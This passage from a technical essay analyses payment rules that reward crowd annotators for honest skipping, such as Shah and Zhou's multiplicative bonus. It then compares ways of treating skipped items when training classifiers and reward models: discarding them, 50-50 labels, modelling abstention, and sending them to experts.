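Several payment rules reward honest skipping. The simplest pays for each gold question separately. If the maximum bonus is $M$ and there are $G$ gold questions, each right answer earns $M/G$, each skip earns $TM/G$ and each wrong answer earns nothing. This is the partial pay for skips described earlier, and annotators can expect to earn more by answering than by skipping only when their confidence is above $T$.

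Shah and Zhou narrow the choice with a condition they call "no free lunch". A worker who attempts some gold questions and gets all of those wrong must receive no bonus. The additive rule violates this condition because she still collects money for the gold questions she skipped.

To see why only the multiplying bonus is left, fix a worker's results on all the gold questions except one. Let $f$ be the bonus she receives for each outcome on the remaining question. If her confidence is exactly $T$, answering and skipping must have the same expected value, or she would be on the wrong side of the threshold at a slightly different confidence. Therefore

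$$T f(\text{right}) + (1-T) f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

If she gets one gold question wrong and skips the others, the no-free-lunch condition makes her bonus zero. If she had answered one of the skipped questions, the equation requires the weighted average of her bonuses for a right and a wrong answer to be zero too. Neither bonus can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this for the other skipped questions shows that one wrong answer must reduce the bonus to zero, however many questions she gets right.

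With $f(\text{wrong}) = 0$, the equation becomes $f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})/T$. Each right answer must therefore multiply the bonus by $1/T$, and the maximum bonus determines the starting amount. Anyone who makes one mistake loses the whole bonus, even though the condition seems to concern only workers who get everything wrong.

The same equation sets a minimum payment for honest skipping. Since the bonus for a wrong answer can't be negative, a skip must be worth at least $T$ times as much as a right answer. Each time a perfect worker replaces an answer with a skip, they must therefore keep at least $T$ times their previous bonus, so someone who skips every gold question must receive at least $MT^G$. Shah and Zhou's rule pays exactly this minimum, and it also pays random guessers less than any other rule that rewards honest skipping.

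The table gives the expected bonus in cents for two-option questions, with a threshold of 0.75 and a maximum of 80 cents.

| Worker | Multiplying, 3 gold questions | Multiplying, 10 gold questions | Adding, any number of gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, 100% accurate | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Answers everything, 95% accurate | 68.6 | 47.9 | 76 |
| Skips everything | 33.75 | 4.5 | 60 |
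| Guesses on everything | 10 | 0.08 | 40 |

The additive rule is expensive because it pays 40 cents for guesses. Under the multiplying rule, going from three to ten gold questions nearly eliminates the pay for guessing and for skipping everything, but it also cuts the 95% accurate worker's bonus by about 30%. Her bonus also becomes less predictable here, with its standard deviation rising from 28 cents to 39, although Shah and Zhou write that more gold questions reduce the variance of payments.

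### Skipping everything has to earn something

A project may not want to pay a bonus to someone who provides no labels. Shah and Zhou therefore consider a stricter condition, under which a worker who answers no gold questions correctly gets no bonus, even if she skipped them all. They prove that no payment rule can meet this condition and still reward honest skipping in general.

A worker who is below the threshold on every question has no reason to skip them all, because she would get no bonus, whereas a guess might earn something.

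The condition also gives workers who know some of the answers a reason to answer questions they should skip. Suppose a task has two questions, one of which is gold, and the threshold is 0.75. A worker is certain about one question and 60% confident about the other. If the uncertain question is the gold one, skipping it earns nothing, while answering it gives her a 60% chance of the bonus. If it isn't gold, her answer doesn't affect her pay. She therefore does best by answering both, even though her confidence in the second answer is below the threshold.

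Shah and Zhou find one exception, where every question is gold and the worker's confidence is above the threshold on at least one of them. A project that already knew every answer would not need to buy labels, though the exception might be useful for exams. If workers must also choose between several levels of confidence, no rule works even in the exceptional case.

This rules out paying only for correct labels, which is probably the easiest scheme to defend to whoever is paying for the data. Annotators who skip everything must still get a bonus, though it can be as small as the 4.5 cents in the table.

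### What the proof assumes about workers

The rule encourages a worker to act on her confidence, even when it is unjustified. If she is 95% sure that a polished but wrong solution is correct, she will expect to earn more by answering than by skipping. A project that knows its annotators are overconfident could raise the threshold for answering, but people are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so no single correction suits both.

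Her answers may also be right or wrong together, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose two gold questions both depend on whether the guidelines count "Berlin" as a place when it stands for a government. She is 70% sure of her reading of the guidelines, and the threshold is 0.75. If her chances on the two questions were independent, answering both would multiply her expected bonus by (0.7/0.75)², or 0.87. But the same reading determines both answers, so she has a 70% chance of multiplying the bonus by 1.78. Answering both therefore raises her expected bonus by 24%, even though she is below the threshold on each question. The additive rule doesn't have this problem, because it pays for each question separately.

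Shah and Zhou also assume that workers try to maximise their expected earnings. Their reason is that workers often complete tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck average out. The assumption is reasonable for a worker who thinks about her daily total, but not for one who minds each lost bonus.

Suppose a worker values a bonus of $x$ cents at $\sqrt{x}$, so that each extra cent matters less to her. She should answer only when

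$$p\sqrt{\frac{b}{T}} > \sqrt{b}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \sqrt{T}$$

A threshold of 0.75 therefore becomes 0.87 for her, and she skips many questions that the project wants her to answer.

The project's organizers can correct for this if they know how she values money. For the square-root worker, each right answer should multiply the bonus by $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$, which brings her threshold back to 0.75. To keep the maximum at 80 cents with three gold questions, the bonus would have to start at 14.2 cents instead of 33.75. Shah and Zhou prove that such a correction exists for any way of valuing money in which more is always better. But workers in a crowd differ in how they value money, and under the corrected bonus, one who cares only about expected earnings would answer whenever their confidence is above 56%.

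Even a worker who meets all these assumptions may have little reason to care about any one decision. Suppose three of 100 questions are gold, the threshold is 0.75, and she expects a bonus of about 50 cents. Answering a question on which she is 60% confident lowers her expected bonus by a fifth if the question is gold. The chance of that is 3%, so the answer costs her about 0.3 cents on average. She could easily care more about her approval rating or the few seconds it takes to decide.

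The amounts in the Mechanical Turk experiments were also sometimes tiny. In the flag task, the bonus started at 0.2 cents and doubled with each right answer to one of eight gold questions, up to 51 cents. A worker who skipped all eight would have kept the 0.2 cents, which satisfies the theorem but can't have been much of an incentive.

Shah and Zhou expect the mathematics to matter mainly in the long run, if a platform adopts their rule as its standard and workers or bloggers start looking for ways to beat it. A rule that pays guessers well would then attract more guessing, but under their rule workers would have no better strategy than skipping when they should, as long as its assumptions hold.

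### More than a choice between answering and skipping

Shah and Zhou extend the rule to several levels of confidence. In the graded version of their Golden Gate Bridge task, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and changed with each gold question as follows.

| Worker's choice | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely sure" | × 1.5 | × 0 |
| "Moderately sure" | × 1.4 | × 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | No answer, × 1 | No answer, × 1 |

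With these multipliers, a worker earns the most by skipping below 56% confidence, choosing "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and choosing "absolutely sure" above 83%. The uniqueness theorem also holds under a weaker no-free-lunch condition, which applies only when the worker marked every attempted gold answer with the highest confidence and got them all wrong.

This version penalizes honest mistakes less, because a wrong answer marked "moderately sure" only halves the bonus. It also penalizes guessing less. Someone who guessed on all three gold questions would expect about 2.5 cents if she marked every answer "absolutely sure" and 5.1 cents if she marked them all "moderately sure". She would still earn more by skipping everything, which pays 5.9 cents.

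If a worker can rule out some of the answers, skipping also discards that knowledge. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) let workers select every answer that might be right. In their example, one worker thinks an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each must choose one answer, they may choose "leopard" and "jaguar". If each can select two, "cheetah" gets the most votes.

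Under their payment rule, the bonus falls by a fixed share $\rho$ for each extra answer selected on a gold question, and a worker gets no bonus if she leaves out the right answer on any gold question. Suppose $\rho$ is 20% and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the right answer is cheetah, 30% that it is leopard and 10% that it is jaguar. On one gold question, selecting cheetah alone earns her 60% of the maximum on average. Selecting cheetah and leopard earns 90% × 0.8, or 72%, and selecting all three earns 64%. She should therefore leave out jaguar, although she thinks it is possible.

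Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can always make workers select every answer they think could be correct. Their own rule does so only if workers never give an answer a nonzero probability below $\rho$, an assumption they defend with psychological research suggesting that people don't distinguish finely between degrees of belief. If workers do make finer distinctions, the rule still leads them to select the answers they consider reasonably likely. Selecting every option amounts to skipping, and with two options the scheme reduces to the ordinary skip rule with a threshold of $1-\rho$.

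They tested the scheme on Mechanical Turk in three experiments on languages, animals and textures, each with more than 200 workers. Unlike the earlier tests of the skip option, these allow a direct test of pay, because the researchers randomly assigned some workers to the same interface with a fixed bonus. Taken together, the number of answers workers selected and how often they included the right one differed significantly between the two payments in all three experiments, so pay seems to have affected how people used the interface. However, the statistical test treated each worker's responses as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers also didn't test whether the combined labels improved.

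### Betting on an answer

*Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) tested a way of paying for confidence that avoids the problem of risk. Each of 300 Mechanical Turk workers listened to 20 ten-second recordings and said whether they could hear a jackhammer. The researchers had mixed in the sounds of drilling and idling engines to make this difficult.

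They randomly assigned the workers to three versions of the task. One asked only for an answer, and another also asked for a confidence rating from 50% to 100%. In the betting version, workers chose whether a bonus would depend on their answer being correct or on a lottery with a stated chance of winning. They made this choice five times for each recording, as the lottery's chance rose from 50% to 90%, and the software picked one choice at random to decide the bonus. If a worker chose her answer over a 60% lottery but not over a 70% lottery, the researchers recorded her confidence as 65%.

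The prize is the same either way, so a worker should choose whichever option she thinks is more likely to win, however much she dislikes risk. The square-root worker would switch to the lottery at the same confidence level as anyone else. A project could offer a skip option this way by letting annotators either answer and win 4 cents if they are right, or skip for a 75% chance of winning 4 cents. This would cost as much as the additive rule, because someone who skipped every gold question would still win three-quarters of the prizes on average.

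Workers in both the rating and the betting versions gave more accurate yes-or-no answers than those who weren't asked about confidence, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. In the rating version, the bonus depended only on whether the answer was right, so workers gained nothing by rating their confidence honestly. The improvement therefore probably came from the extra step, which let workers reconsider and change their answer, and not from the bets. Méndez Méndez and colleagues also suspect that workers paid more attention, but they had no records of how workers used the interface.

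When the researchers combined confidence reports from only a few workers per recording, betting and ratings produced labels of similar quality, but betting produced better labels as the number of workers grew. Betting took a median of 7.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 for ratings and 6.5 for answers alone, though the betting and ratings figures come from later samples of only 20 workers each. The researchers estimate that asking about confidence improved the yes-or-no labels as much as adding a second annotator would, while taking about 10% more time.

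Workers seem to have followed the instructions. Only 44 of 2,000 sets of bets were inconsistent, for example because a worker went back to betting on her answer after choosing a lottery with a lower chance of winning. But the workers may not have bet well. Méndez Méndez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people failed to maximise their winnings. Every worker had to answer every question, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would skip at the right point if they were offered a single lottery in place of an answer.

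### When there is no answer key

All these schemes need gold questions, but only some preference pairs, such as pairs of programs that can be tested, have a right answer. For other pairs, a project could treat an expert panel's choice as the right answer. An annotator who wants the bonus then has to predict the panel's preference, which may differ from her own.

Projects are also likely to choose gold pairs on which the experts all agreed, and those tend to be easy. This can defeat the payment rule, which relies on the gold questions being a random sample of the task. If annotators notice that every gold pair has an obvious winner, they can conclude that a pair they find difficult isn't gold. Guessing or skipping will then make no difference to their bonus, so the rule gives them no reason to skip the pairs that the project wants them to skip.

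Ding and Zhou suggest a scheme that could work without gold questions. "Unsure" pays $T$, a label that matches the crowd's combined label pays 1, and any other label pays 0. They argue that a worker with confidence $c$ expects to earn $c$ by answering, so she should answer when $c$ is above $T$. But this is true only if the combined label is always right.

Suppose instead that the majority is right with probability $q$ on a two-option question, and that its errors are independent of the worker's. She matches it when both are right or both are wrong, so answering pays more than skipping only if

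$$cq + (1-c)(1-q) > T$$

With $T$ at 0.75, a worker needs to be at least 81% confident for answering to be worthwhile if the majority is right 90% of the time, and 92% confident if it is right 80% of the time. If the majority is right only 75% of the time, even a worker who is certain gains nothing by answering. The rule therefore discourages good annotators most on the questions that the majority most often gets wrong.

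Paying annotators for matching the majority can reward false labels when an annotator can predict the majority's mistake. Suppose she is almost certain that a polished solution is wrong but thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will accept it. She expects to earn 0.2 for labelling it honestly, 0.75 for skipping and 0.8 for endorsing it.

Paying annotators to match the majority also gives those with minority tastes a reason to misreport them. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a formal apology and 30% a plain one, and each is paid for matching the majority of five others. That majority will favour the formal apology about 84% of the time. An annotator who prefers the plain one can expect 0.16 of the full payment if she says so, 0.75 if she skips, and 0.84 if she pretends to prefer the formal one.

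If every annotator chooses the option that pays most, all the labels will favour formal apologies, and the data will not show that 30% disagree. The project may take the perfect agreement as a sign of quality. Raising the payment for skipping to 0.9 would not recover the minority view, because annotators on both sides would then earn more by skipping.

Peer prediction is an approach to paying for answers that nobody can check. According to Shah and colleagues, these schemes usually ask workers for extra information, such as a prediction of how others will answer, and generally offer weaker guarantees than gold questions.

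A simple scheme rewards an annotator for agreeing with a peer more often than chance would predict. It scores 1 if the two agree on an item and 0 if they don't, then subtracts the rate at which their answers to different items agree. An annotator who always chooses the first response earns nothing on average, because they agree with the peer as often on different items as on the same one.

This idea can work with a skip option. Suppose the correct program comes first in half of the pairs and the peer is right 70% of the time. An annotator with confidence $c$ agrees with the peer on the same pair with probability $0.3 + 0.4c$, and her answers agree with the peer's answers to different pairs half the time. Her expected score is the difference, $0.4c - 0.2$, which is zero for a guess and 0.1 at 75% confidence. If a skip pays 0.1, she should skip when her confidence is below 75%. But setting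 this payment requires knowing the peer's accuracy. If the peer were right 90% of the time, the same payment would lead her to answer whenever her confidence was above 62.5%.

Correcting for chance stops annotators from earning money by ignoring the items, but peer scoring still penalizes minority tastes. If 70% of annotators prefer formal apologies, and the formal one comes first half the time, an annotator in the majority can expect a score of 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. One who prefers the plain apology and says so can expect −0.2, but she can earn 0.2 by pretending to agree with the majority.

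Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, propose bets on how an item's rating will compare with the rating of a random item. These bets can reveal what a participant has learned about the item even if the ratings are biased and participants differ in their initial beliefs or attitudes to risk. For instance, raters who are generous to every response don't change which of two responses is rated higher. But the winning bet still depends on other people's ratings, so an annotator who likes a blunt apology but expects most people to dislike it should presumably bet against it.

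A project that wants to know annotators' own preferences would do better to pay them the same amount whether they choose either response or skip. It could limit performance bonuses to pairs with checkable answers that look like the other pairs and are about as difficult. Flat pay doesn't stop an annotator from skipping everything to save effort, but the checkable pairs can help identify one who does. If she also skips checkable pairs that most of her colleagues get right, the project has a reason to look at how she is working without judging her taste.

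## What should be done with the skipped items in training?

Discarding skipped items is usually the safest default, as long as the project checks which kinds of items it loses. The project could instead record each skip as a 50-50 label, treat the skip as evidence about the item, or send the item to someone better able to judge it.

| Treatment | What it adds to the training loss | When it suits a skip | Main risk |
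|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Nothing | The remaining data still cover similar items | Hard items and avoided topics become rarer |
| 50-50 label | A penalty for any gap between the two rewards | The annotator found the responses equally good | The model learns that a good and a bad response are equal |
| Treat the skip as evidence | A penalty for having predicted an answer | Annotators skip more often when an item is close to the line between two classes | Annotators may skip for other reasons |
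| Send to a better judge | The loss for an ordinary label | Somebody else can settle the question | Cost, and labels that reflect the judge's taste |

### What a 50-50 label does to the rewards

Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the gap between the rewards that a model gives to two responses. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, written in terms of the gap. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, give the usual loss for fitting it. In the notation used here, with $y = 1$ if the annotator chose A and $y = 0$ if she chose B, the loss for one pair is

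$$L = -y\log P - (1-y)\log(1-P)$$

Kim and Choi use only the labels 0 and 1, but setting $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for ties. The slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = P - y$$

Training moves the gap in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength proportional to $y - P$. If the gap is 2, $P$ is 0.88. A label favouring A then widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, while a 50-50 label narrows it with a strength of 0.38, about three times as much. A discarded pair does not directly change the gap, though its rewards can still change as the model learns from other pairs.

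Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together, one correct and one dangerously wrong. Seventy know enough to judge, and 90% of them choose the correct answer. The other 30 skip. If the project discards the skips, the best-fitting probability that an annotator prefers the correct answer is 90%, and the gap between the two answers' rewards is 2.2. If the project codes the skips as 50-50, the probability falls to 78% and the gap to 1.27. Training a language model with the smaller gap steers it less strongly away from the dangerous answer.

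The damage is worse on specialised questions. If only ten of the 100 annotators can judge and the other 90 skip, coding the skips as 50-50 lowers the probability to 54% and the gap to 0.16, even though the ten who can judge are as sure as before.

The 50-50 label is wrong here because it reflects only the annotator's uncertainty. She may think each response is equally likely to be better, but the loss treats $y$ as the share of people who would prefer A, and people who understood the question would not split evenly.

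Coding skips this way also cancels much of the benefit of letting annotators skip, because a 50-50 label has the same effect on the rewards, on average, as a random guess, though with less noise. If the 30 who didn't know had guessed, about 15 would have chosen each response, and the best-fitting probability would again have been 78%.

Genuine ties should be treated differently from other skips. If annotators find two apologies equally good and the project discards the pair, the reward model may still score the longer one higher because annotators preferred longer responses elsewhere in the data. Keeping the pair with a 50-50 label corrects this.

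Researchers who simulate annotators distinguish skips from ties. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences, includes an artificial teacher that answers 50-50 when two clips have nearly the same total reward and skips when both totals fall below a threshold. *RIME* (2024) uses the same definitions. With a skip threshold of 10, this teacher would skip a pair of clips with total rewards of 1 and 8, even though one is much better than the other. Coding that skip as a tie would teach the reward model that the clips are equally good, which contradicts the simulation's own rewards.

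### What goes missing when a project discards skips

Annotators skip hard items more often, so discarding the skips leaves too few hard items in the dataset, though the effect can be small. In the consumer complaints that Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analysed, workers skipped the least clear tenth about six times as often as the clearest tenth. If those skips were discarded, the least clear tenth would still supply about 9% of the labels, compared with about 10.6% for the clearest.

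A project can restore the original mix of items by weighting each label by one divided by the response rate for items of its kind. Labels on the least clear complaints would get a weight of 1.21, and those on the clearest would get 1.03. Weighting doesn't add information, though, and it gives more influence to any mistakes in the labels on hard items.

Dropping the skipped items works only if the labels that annotators gave are typical of the ones they withheld. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume something close to this, that among items with the same features, the true class doesn't affect whether the annotator answers. The assumption can easily fail for preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a formal apology to a plain one, and those who prefer the plain one skip half the time because they find their choice hard to defend. Out of 100 annotators, 60 choose the formal apology, 20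 choose the plain one and 20 skip. Support for the formal apology is then 75% among the kept labels. Weighting by the features of the pair can't correct this, because everyone saw the same pair.

Weighting also fails when annotators skip every item of some kind, because there are no labels to weight. The simulated teacher in *B-Pref* never compares two poor clips, so a reward model trained on its answers has to infer from other comparisons which of two poor clips is worse. If everyone on a team declines to read graphic abuse, the project has no labels on responses to it.

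Discarding skipped items from the test data can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a model is 95% accurate on the items that annotators kept and 60% accurate on the 15% they skipped, its accuracy across all items is just under 90%, but the test would show 95%. A project that discards skips from training should therefore still pay for reliable labels on a random sample of all items for its test set, including ones that annotators would skip.

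### Can a model learn hard items from easy ones?

Losing hard items matters less if a model trained on easy ones can handle them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that pretrained language models often can. They adapted models to a task using easy examples and tested them on hard ones, under seven definitions of hardness. Six relied on human measures such as school grade level, and one on a model's loss. Some models trained on easy data did as well on hard test items as models trained on hard data.

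Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be better to buy than hard data, even for a project focused mainly on hard items, because hard data usually cost more and contain more errors. This supports discarding skipped items and perhaps spending the money on more items that annotators can label.

The finding seems to conflict with the theory of simpler classifiers. In the logistic model that Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analyse, labels are least predictable at the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. Labels for items near the boundary can be especially informative, but annotators tend to skip those items. A likely explanation is that a pretrained model already has much of the knowledge it needs for the hard items, and the easy examples mainly show it what the task is. A small classifier without that knowledge has to find the boundary from the labels.

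Skipped items may also differ from kept ones in ways other than difficulty. A model trained on primary-school science questions is still answering science questions when it is given secondary-school ones, but a model trained on comparisons of polite emails may not be able to rank responses to threats, even if a willing annotator would find the task easy. Kept items aren't always easy either, since annotators also keep those on which they are confidently wrong. Before relying on easy data, a project could train a model on the kept items and test it on a few hundred skipped ones that experts have labelled.

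### Moving the boundary towards "unsure" items

If annotators tend to be unsure about items near the boundary between two classes, a classifier might use their "unsure" answers to locate that boundary. Takeoka and colleagues found that annotators were somewhat more likely to answer "unsure" for images of dogs and wolves near the boundary, and built a method on this idea.

Their classifier gives each image a score $f$, which is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero at the boundary. It learns from the labelled images in the usual way, and for each "unsure" image it also pays a penalty that grows as the score moves away from zero. Takeoka and colleagues tried three penalties: the squared score, its absolute value, and a logarithmic version,

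$$-\log \sigma(f) - \log(1-\sigma(f))$$

where $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The logarithmic penalty is exactly twice the loss for a 50-50 label. The method therefore amounts to 50-50 coding with an adjustable weight, and it has the same weakness. An annotator who doesn't know huskies may be unsure about a photograph that any dog owner would recognise, and the penalty then moves the boundary towards an image that should be far from it.

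The weight given to "unsure" answers in training controls how much harm they can do. Takeoka and colleagues found that a weight of 100 made the classifier ignore its ordinary labels, while a tiny weight made the "unsure" answers useless. They recommend a weight greater than 1 divided by the number of "unsure" items, but no higher than 1.

The method did best on artificial data. With ten simulated annotators labelling handwritten zeros and sixes, it clearly beat the alternatives when there were only 100 to 300 responses in total, though one alternative caught up as the number of responses grew. But the simulated annotators were unsure about exactly the images closest to the boundary, so the data were guaranteed to have the pattern the method depends on.

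The researchers trained classifiers on 100 of the real photographs and tested them on the other 300. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With one annotator's labels, the best versions of the method raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.84 for one type of classifier and from 0.74 to 0.78 for another. These gains are small, given that the improved classifiers' results varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs.

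The test with all five annotators doesn't support the method. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 for every approach, so none of the classifiers could tell dogs from wolves, even though a classifier trained on a single annotator's labels could. Takeoka and colleagues point to a higher F1 score, which combines the share of one class that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Their method scored at most 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative. On a test set with equal numbers of dogs and wolves, a classifier that put every image in that class would score 0.67.

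Takeoka and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to annotators who are rarely unsure. Their example formula divides the number of responses by one more than the number of "unsure" answers. Applied to their own annotators, it gives the highest weight, 25, to the person who never answered "unsure" in 25 responses, who is apparently also the one with only 60% accuracy. The other four would get weights between 3 and 11. Gold questions would be a much safer basis for such weights.

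### When a refusal is evidence

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan use skips more cautiously, by estimating from the data how closely skipping follows difficulty. Their model predicts both the label and the probability $r$ that the annotator will give one. In its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \eta_0 + \eta_1 U$$

where $U$ is the classifier's predictive entropy for the item. If annotators skip uncertain items more often, $\eta_1$ is negative. Each skip adds $-\log(1-r)$ to the loss, so the model pays a large penalty if it was confident that the annotator would answer. Each answer adds $-\log r$ as well as the usual loss for the label.

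If skipping has nothing to do with difficulty, the estimate of $\eta_1$ should be close to zero and the skips will have little effect on the classifier. A fixed 50-50 label would still affect training in that case. A preference project could adapt the model by letting $r$ depend on the reward gap, though Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan didn't test their model on preferences. If annotators skipped as often on wide gaps as on narrow ones, the skips would have little effect on the rewards.

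They also derive how much can be learned from asking for one label:

$$K = rJ + r(1-r)\,qq^{\top}$$

Here $J$ is the information in the label if the annotator gives one, and $q$ measures how strongly the odds of an answer depend on the model's parameters. The term $rJ$ is the information in a label multiplied by the chance of getting one. The rest is the information gained from seeing whether the annotator answers. It is zero when she is certain to answer or certain to skip, because the outcome is then known in advance.

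A refusal can improve the classifier only if the chance of an answer depends on where the classifier's boundary lies and other causes of skipping don't account for the same pattern. If annotators skip long complaints, and those are also the ones near the boundary, a skip may reflect only length. The researchers therefore included length in their analysis of the real complaints. The project also needs answers and refusals on items of varying difficulty, because items that are all equally hard can't show the effect of difficulty.

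Under this model, a refusal exactly at the boundary carries no direct information about where the boundary is. Entropy peaks there, so a small shift in the boundary hardly changes the entropy at that point. The same shift does change the entropy a little to either side, so refusals there are informative. Takeoka and colleagues, by contrast, treat every "unsure" item as if it belonged on the boundary.

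Treating skips as evidence has made very little difference in practice. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan ran 500 simulations in which an algorithm chose items for an annotator who skipped uncertain ones. In one setting, counting the value of skips when choosing items reduced the avoidable error by 23%, or only about 0.01 percentage points. In the five other settings where skipping depended on difficulty, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

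Allowing for the chance of a skip when choosing items helped much more. When skipping depended strongly on difficulty, an algorithm that always chose the most uncertain items got answers to only about 20% of its requests. One that multiplied the value of each label by the chance of receiving it got answers to about 40%, and after 900 requests it had less than a third as much avoidable error as the first. Counting the value of the refusals as well reduced the error by only another 2%.

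The researchers then replayed the real workers' abstentions on the complaints. They started each algorithm with 300 randomly chosen requests and let it choose up to 600 more. The table shows the share of test complaints that the resulting classifiers got wrong, averaged over ten workers and 30 runs.

| How the algorithm chose complaints | 150 more requests | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
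| At random | 26.0% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Highest entropy | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Value of the label × chance of an answer | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| The same, plus the value of the refusal | 25.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

Choosing the complaints with the highest entropy worked best at the two smallest budgets, and the full method had the lowest error at the two largest. The full method's advantage over the version that ignored the value of refusals was statistically significant at both larger budgets, but at 600 requests it was only about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one complaint in a test set of 900. Its lead over the entropy method at 600 requests was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only one of the ten workers individually showed a clear benefit.

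Even this result is probably optimistic, because the replay used benchmark labels, and real workers' errors would make both the labels and the skips harder to learn from. For most projects, predicting which annotator is likely to answer seems more useful than learning from skips.

### "Unsure" as part of a soft label

An "unsure" answer can be more informative when the annotator says which options she is unsure about. In a study by Pavlovic and colleagues, annotators did this for each digit an image might show. The researchers counted each "unsure" as a full or half vote and averaged the votes into soft labels, which spread the probability over several digits.

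They compared networks trained on these soft labels with networks trained only on the majority answer. The table gives the results for LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on images where annotators' answers differed. Divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the annotators' soft labels, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten digits | Accuracy, blended digits | Divergence, handwritten | Divergence, blended |
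|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 73.7% | 60.7% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts as half | 76.6% | 65.1% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts in full | 77.2% | 65.5% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by three to five percentage points and brought the network's probabilities much closer to people's judgements. On images where all the annotators agreed, LeNet's divergence from those judgements hardly changed. Pavlovic and colleagues also found that networks trained on soft labels were less confident about the images that more people had marked "unsure". For LeNet on handwritten digits, the correlation between confidence and the number of "unsure" marks was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels.

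It isn't clear how much the "unsure" answers contributed. Soft labels also record disagreement between people who answered "yes" to different digits, and the researchers did not train a network on soft labels that left out the "unsure" answers. Counting an "unsure" in full or as half made little difference, so much of the benefit may have come from the disagreement.

Pavlovic and colleagues also deliberately used a toy setting, with images of simple digits and small networks, and they warn against assuming similar results for language or medical images. An annotator who is unsure whether a digit is 1 or 7 has still ruled out the other eight digits. But a preference pair has only two options, so an annotator who is unsure between them has ruled out nothing, and the same method would turn her answer into a 50-50 label.

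### Sending skips to a better judge

A better-informed judge can supply the label that the annotator couldn't. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing preference pairs and used people, language models and reward models to check the labels. About 26 million pairs passed, and the other 14 million went into a discarded pool.

The researchers later recovered some of that pool by reversing the labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. Adding these pairs raised their best reward model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, with gains on every benchmark. Each discarded pair already had a label that the checks suggested was wrong, and reversing a wrong choice between two options gives the right one. The same method can't be used on skipped pairs, because they have no label to reverse.

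Liu and colleagues also call the finding "purely empirical". They lacked the resources to check the reversed labels thoroughly, and they accept that some of the discarded pairs may have been useful as they were. Still, the result shows that a pair can be valuable after failing a quality check, so a project should store its skipped items even if it leaves them out of training.

Their comparison of ways to check labels is more relevant to skips. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each result. The starting model's average score was 71.0.

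| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language model assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain could be noise, because models trained on the three sets before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is less likely to be noise. In the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. When an annotator skips an item because she can't verify a claim, the better judge may be the same annotator with a search engine and more time.

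Language models alone did much worse as judges. Filtering pairs with them added only 0.1 points, and showing them similar pairs that people had already labelled added another 0.9. Current models may be better judges than those Liu and colleagues used, so before relying on them, a project should test them on skipped items that experts have labelled.

Experts cost more, and whether they are worth it depends on how badly ordinary annotators would do on the skipped items. By the rule of squared margins, a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time scores 0.64. If ordinary annotators would be right 55% of the time, each of their labels scores 0.01, so one expert label is worth about 64 of theirs. If they would be right 70% of the time, an expert label is worth only four. An expert who charges five times as much is well worth the money in the first case but slightly too expensive in the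 second.

For the price of that expert label, the project could instead buy five labels on new, easier items. If ordinary annotators are 80% accurate on these, the five labels have a combined score of 1.8, almost three times the expert label's score. The expert label is still the better purchase if the model can't apply what it learns from easy items to hard ones, but Hase and colleagues' models often could.

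Sending every skip to an expert can be expensive. Suppose annotators skip 15% of 10,000 pairs, each skip or ordinary label costs one unit, and each expert label costs five. The first round costs 10,000 units, and having experts label the 1,500 skipped pairs costs another 7,500, so the project would pay 75% more to get the remaining 15% of its labels.

It could instead start with a random sample of 100 skipped pairs and have two experts judge each one independently, for 1,000 units. If both are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they will agree on about 82% of the pairs. Agreement close to that level would be a good reason to send the experts more skipped pairs. If they agree on only about half, that is no more than two people would by guessing, and the project can discard the remaining skips without losing much. But high agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because experts can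 make the same mistake.

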